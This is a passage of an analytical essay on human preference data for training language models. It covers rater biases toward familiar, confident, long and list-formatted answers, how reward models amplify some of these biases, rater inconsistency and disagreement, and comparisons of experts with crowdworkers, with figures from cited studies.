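π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting the reward with its typicality term turns the exponential into three factors:

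exp(r_true / β) × π_ref(y | x)^(α/β) × exp(ε / β)

The last factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears in the rescaling. The middle one combines with the π_ref already in the formula, which leaves

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If raters did not prefer typical text, α would be 0, γ would be 1, and equally useful responses would keep their original proportions. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 widens the gaps between them.

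Suppose a base model gives one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, γ is 1.57. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to that power and rescaling gives about 65% and 35%. With β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the split becomes 94% to 6%, so users would rarely see the second answer even though it is just as good.

By the same arithmetic, the less typical 40% answer becomes as likely as the 60% answer only if its true reward is higher by (α + β) × log(0.6/0.4). At β = 0.1 and α = 0, that gap is 0.04, so raters judging on usefulness alone would need to prefer the 40% answer only 51% of the time. At α = 0.57, the gap is 0.27, and they would need to prefer it about 57% of the time. A better answer can still win, but not if it is only slightly better and its wording is unfamiliar.

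These figures are only illustrative, because the fitted α applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. For two responses of equal length, dividing α by the number of tokens corrects for this. The split for ten-token jokes at β = 0.1 would then be 65% to 35% instead of 94% to 6%. For 200-token answers it would be 60.3% to 39.7%, an effect too small to notice. The direction of the effect follows from the model, but the HelpSteer estimate doesn't establish that the effect is large.

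Other evidence shows that the narrowing is real and that the base model's variety survives it. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. When they asked for several states with a probability for each, the stated probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, asking for several responses with their probabilities made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. However, the technique's success does not identify the cause of the narrowing. The paper lists other causes that researchers have proposed, including reliance on a single reward model and the earlier stage of training on written examples.

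### Confidence

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an older study that tested the effect of confident wording by varying it directly. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative, sound unsure, use complex language or use simple language. Some crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs and others scored overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

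Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in answers written to sound unsure than in answers written without a style instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The unsure answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks were not fully independent, but expecting assertiveness to hide errors would not by itself lead them to find fewer errors in the unsure answers.

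Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not establish the direction of influence, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good. They also found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers, so complexity was a partly valid cue.

Another part of the study suggests that a rater's separate scores may not be independent judgments. The researchers sometimes replaced a response with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly rated these responses as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. Their overall impression seems to have influenced their scores for specific qualities. Refusals to answer also counted for much more in overall scores than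 factual errors, which take more knowledge or effort to notice.

This also favors the long, kind answer to the alendronate question. If it recommends breakfast without hedging, a crowdworker has even less reason to look for the leaflet.

### Length and layout

In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in several datasets, two of which appear in the table. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two anonymous models their own questions and vote for the better answer. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judges the responses.

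| Feature of the response | Preferred by people (Arena) | Rejected by people (Arena) | Preferred by GPT-4 (AlpacaEval) | Rejected by GPT-4 (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |

The responses people preferred were on average 20% longer and more often contained lists and bold text. The differences are mostly larger for GPT-4, but the comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different prompts and responses.

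This pattern doesn't show that people voted for the formatting. Stronger models may write longer answers with more lists, so voters who cared only about content could produce the same pattern. Length also depends on the question, and raters disagree about how much they want. To isolate formatting, the researchers took responses that contained a feature and made copies without it. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each 50% of the time. The researchers tested only models, so they didn't measure how much human raters share this bias.

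### Where reward models go further than people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) also tested how isolated features affect people's judgments. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, and ideally differed only in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

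People chose the padded answer 33.7% of the time, and the reward models chose it 60.1%. For answers full of jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Across all five features, the average correlation between the amount of a feature and preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. With about 90 usable pairs per feature, the human percentages have a margin of error of eight to ten points, much smaller than the percentage gaps between people and the reward models.

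People and reward models had similar preferences on some features. Reward models chose the more structured version, usually one with a list, 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, and reward models slightly less often. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The preference for lists therefore seems to come from people, though much of the preference for padding and jargon does not.

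The training data suggest how a reward model could come to favor jargon even though people don't. All four reward models were trained on Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. Jargon often appears alongside other things that raters value, such as detail on a technical question. A reward model that cannot judge the detail can still detect the jargon, and the Bradley-Terry formula provides no way to tell which of the two led to the preference.

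Reinforcement learning can then magnify the mistake. A reward model that had learned only this 54.4% pattern would add about 0.18 to the reward of any answer with jargon. If half of a language model's answers contained jargon before training, and the answers were otherwise equal, that share would rise to about 85% under the formula for π* with β = 0.1. Yet people rejected jargon about four times in five when it was the only difference between answers.

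Zhang, Xiong and colleagues observed both stages in experiments. A reward model trained on data with every list example removed preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the version with a list won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised the figure to 77.5%. Language models trained with biased reward models then used more lists and bold text. The increase was greater when the reward model kept scoring the language model's newest answers during training than when it ranked one fixed batch, since a model with continual feedback can keep moving towards whatever scores well, and adding a list is easier than improving the content.

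The comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* may make people look somewhat more discerning than they are in ordinary rating work. Its crowdworkers judged at most three pairs per study and had to justify each choice, while a rater halfway through a long shift might well settle for the longer answer. For vagueness, the human judges were three of the researchers. Because Skywork's labels come partly from models, some of the excess may come from those labels rather than from how reward models learn. Even so, the gap on padding and jargon is too large to attribute to human raters alone.

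Researchers can also partly repair the learning step. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was rejected. The models' preference for padding fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human figure, and their preference for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the human figure. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model to score quality and formatting separately. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to about 50%, with little change on most tests of its judgment. Such corrections work when the labels are sound but the reward model has learned the wrong pattern from them. They would not help with the confident falsehoods in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, because the crowdworkers themselves had missed the errors.

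## What inconsistency and disagreement among raters reveal

Familiarity, confidence and length tend to make raters agree because they influence many raters in the same way. But raters also contradict one another, and sometimes themselves. A contradiction can mean that someone was guessing, that two raters want different things, or that one knows something the other doesn't.

### One rater judging twice

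The simplest way to check a rater's consistency is to ask the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then chose again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". One would expect stronger preferences to be more stable, but with so few comparisons the gap could be chance.

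Two different crowds could each produce pairs of judgments that match 68% of the time. In one, raters hold a firm view on 36% of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In the other, raters have a leaning on every comparison and follow it 80% of the time, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A third judgment wouldn't separate the two crowds, because all three would match 52% of the time in both. A fourth would separate them only slightly, with all four matching 44% of the time in the first crowd and 41% in the second.

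The coin-tossers in the first crowd have non-attitudes, meaning they answer without holding a view. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to answer almost at random. People without a view may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option to a survey changes the pattern of answers a great deal. A tie option does not serve the same purpose, because calling two responses equally good is also a judgment.

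The second crowd fits what psychologists call constructed preferences. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking, so they build one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The same person may choose A over B in a direct comparison and then give B the higher score. People also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. The patient who picks the kind answer about alendronate on Monday and the curt one on Thursday is constructing a preference. Unlike a non-attitude, such a choice carries some information, because it reflects considerations the person cares about.

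Frequent reversals are evidence against firm first-hand knowledge, because a nurse who knows how to take alendronate will still know it in three days. But consistency isn't evidence that a rater has such knowledge, since a crowdworker who always picks the longer answer is consistent too. In the two-pool example, raters who follow familiarity and raters who follow quality would both repeat 82% of their choices if they judged each pair afresh.

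How consistently raters repeat their own scores also depends on what they are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again much later in reversed order. They gave an identical score in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning and in 16 for overall similarity. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites work in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

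### Identical items with different scores

Few preference datasets show a rater the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose two that contain repeats or near-repeats. The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Most of them chatted with language models about topics of their choice and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The second is *PluriHarms* (2026), for which Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

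Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, but the two scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored a model's reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100. The researchers read and classified all 44 cases.

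| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An accurate explanation of geocaching rules, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

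The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency. They left out repeats with similar scores, so the figure doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings, or even of repeated ratings, are non-attitudes.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a preference that anyone might hold about it, so all 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges ended up in that category almost by definition. The scheme itself therefore produces much of the close match between content and category that they treat as support for it.

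Some of the 44 may be answers scored side by side rather than repeats over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the rater scored two answers that the same model had generated to the same message, and these can be identical. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to someone thanking the model for investment advice, and are unlikely to have recurred word for word on another occasion. A rater who gives two identical answers side by side 100 and 50 may simply believe that one has to win. That would still be a flaw in the data, but it would be weak evidence about whether people's views last.

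The 19.9% rate is also sensitive to which pairs are included. In a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold on a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was 54.9%. PRISM raters saw up to four models answer the same opening prompt, so if the wider pool matched items on their prompts alone, it would include many pairs of different answers that deserved different scores.

### The same request in different words

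The 673 PluriHarms comparisons came from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, one prompt was worse than the other, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail, so a careful rater should have scored it higher. Raters did so by more than 15 points in about 106 comparisons. These are all among the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent, so the 35.7% figure overstates inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also give a stricter count of 78 comparisons (11.6%), which includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between the others.

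In one of the equivalent pairs, about a nuclear reactor, the first prompt asked how to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked how to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. Almost a quarter of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. For another pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% did.

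The difference between the two pairs matters for training. The app prompts averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so individual swings in each direction canceled out, as noise does. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording moved the group as a whole. A reactor engineer could judge whether the two requests are equally dangerous, but most raters could only go by how alarming the words sounded, so the reactor gap looks like part of the shared prior.

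### Why strict raters look consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, whose majority decided whether each PluriHarms prompt scored above 50 for harm. Drawing the panels from only the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. They report a figure of 18.6%, which would suggest that a safety dataset could depend heavily on who rates it, but this apparently also counts 11 verdicts that changed when the panels came from the less consistent half. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, for which a small shift in scores can reverse a majority.

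To decide who was inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes and calculated, for each rater and theme,

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of the rater's scores drawn at random

A ratio well below 1 means the rater treats prompts on the same theme alike. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Raters with low ratios scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than raters with high ratios, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that unstable raters are more permissive.

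The ratio could produce this pattern even if every rater were perfectly stable. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless (0) to extreme (1). Suppose a theme contains prompts at levels 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A strict rater who gives 100 to everything from 0.3 upwards and 0 to the rest scores all five prompts 100, so the variance within the theme is zero and so is the ratio. A lenient rater who follows the same rule but starts at 0.6 gives scores of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100. With the mix of levels that Li and colleagues aimed for, this rater's ratio is about 1.3, which makes them look as if they have no preferences even though they applied their rule consistently. Raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to look inconsistent on this measure.

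Filtering on the ratio may therefore remove lenient raters rather than careless ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model. The ratio varied more between themes than between raters, and age, education, politics and personality barely predicted it. Screening raters by these traits is therefore unlikely to help much, but changing what they judge might.

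### Why different raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied disagreements between raters in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters gave each response its own score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues restored the high-disagreement items that the published version had left out.

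A pair counts as disputed here if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Raters disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was low in both datasets, at 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The last column groups the causes by what the raters seem to differ about.

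| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What raters differ about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Taste or the user's need |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | The user's need |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | The user's need |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% | Values |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% | The user's need |
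| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Values |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Values or taste |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Facts |

People can disagree about taste or values without having any special knowledge. Two people who both understand a poem about refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" can prefer different versions of it. Developers can learn from such disagreements how users' tastes and values vary.

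Other disputes arise because the raters don't know what the user wanted. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have said which was right, but the raters had to guess. Someone who had worked with databases might well guess better by drawing on first-hand knowledge, but the vote alone doesn't show whether a rater had that knowledge or was lucky.

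Private knowledge is clearest when a response contains an error that only some raters can recognize. A HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, a number whose powers produce all the others in the group. One response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and doesn't solve the problem. A rater who has studied number theory will see this, while one who hasn't may be impressed by the confident explanation. Only the first rater's vote contains this private signal.

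Raters rarely seem to disagree because one of them noticed an error that others missed. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and errors played a part in 14% and 24% of those disputes, respectively. In each dataset, that is between 5% and 6% of all pairs, including some where everyone saw the error but some raters thought it mattered less. However, knowledge can also affect votes without causing a dispute, as when two nurses reject the same bad advice.

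### How a reward model hides the split

A reward model can score a pair of responses that raters strongly disagree about more like a clear win than like a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained one on average HelpSteer2 scores and measured the gap between the rewards it gave the two responses in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

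The researchers also tested whether the size of the gap could identify strongly disputed pairs. Ordinary reward models had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label didn't fix this, because the model still gave each response only one number.

Their alternative predicts an average reward and a spread for each response. It treats a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Suppose response A's average reward is 1 higher than response B's. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of raters will prefer A and almost nobody will prefer B. If it is 2, the model predicts that 60% will prefer A and 23% will prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs the same difference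 in reward.

This method matched ordinary reward models in predicting which response raters preferred, and raised the AUC for finding disputed pairs to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A related model that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These improvements are modest, and a wide predicted spread indicates only that raters will disagree, not whether the cause is a factual error or a long list.

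### Disagreement that follows background

If raters with different backgrounds disagree in predictable ways, the cause might be their different experiences. Studying this requires several ratings of the same item and information about the raters. DICES, a 2023 dataset, provides both for conversations that raters judged for safety. The DICES paper presents disagreement as a useful signal for safety evaluation, which commonly reduces it to a majority vote.

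In PRISM, the ranking of 21 models from 2023 depended on where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, one model rose seven places among participants in Africa and another fell seven in Asia. Some of this is probably chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of only 100 people also produced very different winners. Participants also chose their own topics, which affected the scores, but differences remained when people asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked "Does God exist?", and their scores still varied. No model could please everyone. Even the one US participants chose most often won only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

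A rater's background explains little about any single rating. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts accounted for 27%. Frequent social media users and raters who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm scores. They may recognize dangers that others overlook, or they may just be more sensitive to the subject.

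In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, where they normally describe odds rather than distances on the scale. Members of the same group also often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.38 for toxicity among women and the same among men, so a rater's gender leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

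A rater's specific experience may be more informative than a broad demographic category. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community interpreted gang-related language differently from academic raters. Xu and Jurgens also found that demographic traits don't consistently explain ratings on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

### When several answers are acceptable

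Asking raters to choose one response can also create disagreement. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. People in different parts of the country may give either year as the date of Malaysia's independence, and many would accept both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, use this example to argue that picking a single winner discards valid answers.

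Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three of them judged each prompt and could accept any number of its three responses. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more raters. A method that keeps only the top response would have discarded the other accepted responses.

This shows that a forced choice loses information, but it is not in itself evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, a given response would have won a majority 72% of the time, and 80% of prompts would have had at least two such responses, almost exactly the observed 79%. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some describe a coherent local or practical basis for accepting a response that didn't win.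 A participant from Sabah who explains why 1963 matters there contributes knowledge that a tick alone would not convey.

### Training on every label

If disagreement contains information, keeping it in the training data should help. Ali and colleagues tested this with their toxicity ratings, which came from about three people per response. They trained seven language models with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' answers for toxicity.

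| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Using every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. But using the average rating worked almost as well, even though an average doesn't record how much raters disagreed. The benefit may have come from preserving the strength of people's judgments, since a strong objection from one of three raters can shift the average without changing the majority. The poor result for unanimous ratings is also hard to interpret, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, which left little training data.

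The results in *Diverging Preferences* are less favorable to keeping every label. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels predicted individual raters' preferences slightly less well than one trained on majority labels. Its accuracy was 64.8% against 66.3% on MultiPref, and 67.8% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2. Keeping all the labels seems to help only if the model can represent the differences between them.

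Neither experiment tested whether training recovered knowledge that only a few raters had. Methods that estimate each rater's error rates, like the older one tested on simulated cheaters, could even suppress that knowledge. If a nurse is the only rater to reject the breakfast advice about alendronate, and is also alone on other drug questions, such a method is likely to assign the nurse a high error rate. Newer methods that Xu and Jurgens describe model each rater's habits separately, so they could predict that the nurse will dissent on drug questions, but they still couldn't establish that the nurse is right.

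### What one dissenting vote could mean

A small calculation shows how little a dissenting vote reveals. Take pool 1 from the earlier example, whose raters choose the familiar response 90% of the time whatever its quality, and let one rater in 20 be a nurse who picks the better response 90% of the time. The familiar response is better in half of the pairs. An ordinary rater rejects it 10% of the time and a nurse rejects it 50% of the time. When someone rejects it, the probability that they are a nurse is therefore

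0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.21

About four in five dissenting votes are slips.

Asking the dissenting rater again makes it much easier to tell knowledge from error. If a rater's mistakes are independent each time, an ordinary rater rejects the familiar response twice only 1% of the time, while a nurse does so 41% of the time. Someone who rejects it twice would then have a 68% chance of being a nurse.

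Repeating comparisons can't remove the effect of taste, though. Suppose another one in 20 raters dislikes the familiar style and rejects it every time. The probability that someone who dissents twice is a nurse then falls to 26%. More repeats would not help, because these raters always dissent, while nurses occasionally slip. To tell them apart, a developer has to learn why they voted as they did. Someone can check "food stops the drug being absorbed" against the leaflet, but not "too wordy".

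## What experts and people with first-hand experience add

A developer can recruit nurses directly rather than try to identify them in a crowd by their votes. If nurses know something that crowdworkers don't, their labels should differ from the crowd's, and the differences should favor the better response. Most studies can check only whether the labels differ, because few tasks have an answer key. Without one, a difference could also reflect taste or habits the nurses share from their training.

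### Experts on empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts with crowdworkers on 200 text conversations from four datasets. In each conversation, one person describes a problem and another tries to support them. Each dataset had its own questions, 21 across the four, such as whether the supporter validated the person's emotions.

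Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Three of the 21 are about faults, such as dismissing the person's emotions, so a higher score on those is harsher. Crowdworkers were therefore more generous on at least 15 questions.

In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others thought it validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged them to say more. Across the dataset, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

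Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well, which would reflect a shared prior about friendly-sounding replies. Neither training crowdworkers nor averaging their ratings closed the gap with experts. In one dataset, crowdworkers with an hour's training were still less reliable than the experts. In another, the average rating from about three crowdworkers matched the experts less well than the experts matched one another.

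The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median score. But the gap depended on the question. On four questions, the crowd matched the experts' median score better than a typical pair of experts matched each other. These covered warmth, relevance, fluency and whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's experience. (The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the median of three scores is steadier than one expert's score.)

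In one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings matched these first-hand reports more closely than the experts' ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Yet typical pairs of experts agreed with each other on all nine questions, with a kappa of 0.55 or above. The experts shared a standard for good support, but it predicted poorly how a particular person had felt.

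Kumar and colleagues caution that the support-seekers may have scored generously out of politeness, as the crowdworkers may have done. Weighted kappa falls when one group scores lower overall, even if both groups rank the replies the same way. Some of the experts' low agreement may therefore come from stricter scoring rather than from misjudging which replies helped.

### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

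MultiPref allows a direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers on ordinary preference labels, because two of each judged every pair of responses. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

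Jha used only these comparisons because the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the full dataset. Where they disagreed, the "expert majority" depends on the tie-breaking rule, and different rules give a share of opposite winners from 2.5% to 29.8%.

Even the 9.2% may have little to do with expertise, because almost exactly the same figures as Jha's could arise if experts and crowdworkers did not differ at all. Suppose every rater chose the more popular response 65% of the time, the other response 16% and a tie 19%. Two raters would then disagree on 52% of comparisons. If two pairs of raters judged the same comparison and each pair was unanimous, the pairs would give different labels 23% of the time and name opposite winners 9% of the time.

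Some real comparisons are more one-sided than others, which would lower the differences expected by chance, so expertise may still account for some of the gap. A fairer test would regroup the same four raters into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed pairs differed from each other as often as the experts differ from the crowdworkers, the experts' graduate degrees would explain none of the gap.

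Jha's second dataset is also a reason for caution. It has labels from a benchmark's creators and from experts they recruited, and both groups should know the material. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

The expert and crowd labels ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching from one group to the other would change the ranking with probability 0.86. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so differences that cancel out in a ranking can still affect training. Neither ranking result indicates which group was right when they disagreed.

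### Where the gap appears

On some tasks, experts and crowdworkers mostly agree. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers judged whether comments on German parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. An expert then judged 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more (average kappa 0.65) than the crowdworkers agreed with one another (0.47).

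The way the researchers asked the question probably helped. In an early pilot with a single overall question, agreement was very low (kappa = 0.175). They then asked two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, and Krippendorff's alpha in the next pilot was 0.49. The crowdworkers were proficient German speakers who had passed a qualification test, so they may already have had most of the knowledge the task required.

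Crowdworkers and experts can also reach similar results when judging whether statements are true. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowdworkers' combined truthfulness scores rose with experts' scores. This is weaker evidence than agreement on each statement, because combined scores can rise with experts' scores and still be wrong about many statements.

The gaps are much larger for literary texts. In *PO-EMO* (2020), experts labelling the emotions in poems agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.70, while the pooled labels of ten crowdworkers agreed with the experts at only 0.24. The crowd did much better on sadness, at 0.65, than on subtler emotions such as nostalgia or suspense.

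*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares 28 readers trained in graduate writing programs with 516 other college-educated readers. When models imitated authors from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers strongly preferred human writing. The general readers chose the AI text for quality in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. The trained readers also agreed with each other more about writing quality, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 among the others.

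The trained readers may have relied partly on knowing how AI prose tends to go wrong. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the gap between expert and lay preferences on writing quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after developers trained the models further on an author's books. The paper suggests that this training removed the clichés and awkward phrasing that experts had used to recognize AI text. Spotting these flaws is a skill, but it no longer separates experts from other readers once a model stops producing them.

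The remaining differences may be closer to taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes two groups of readers. The first, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to varied vocabulary and readability, while the second, mostly experts, gave more to themes and expressive style. A developer writing a model for the general public might not want the second group's preferences.

In these studies, the gap is small when clear instructions let an attentive person answer from the text and common knowledge, and large when the question relies on a specialist standard, as with empathy theory, or on practice in noticing something subtle, as with literary style. The gap should also be large for the alendronate question, because a crowdworker could not learn from either response that food stops the drug being absorbed. However, no study here compared nurses with crowdworkers on such questions.

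### Claimed and tested expertise

These comparisons also assume that the people counted as experts have real expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested that assumption by asking 73 people whether uses of "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to no one in particular (as in "any expert and their opinions") or to one specific person.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
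| Crowdworkers who listed "English language" as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers without that skill listed | 25 | 69.0% |
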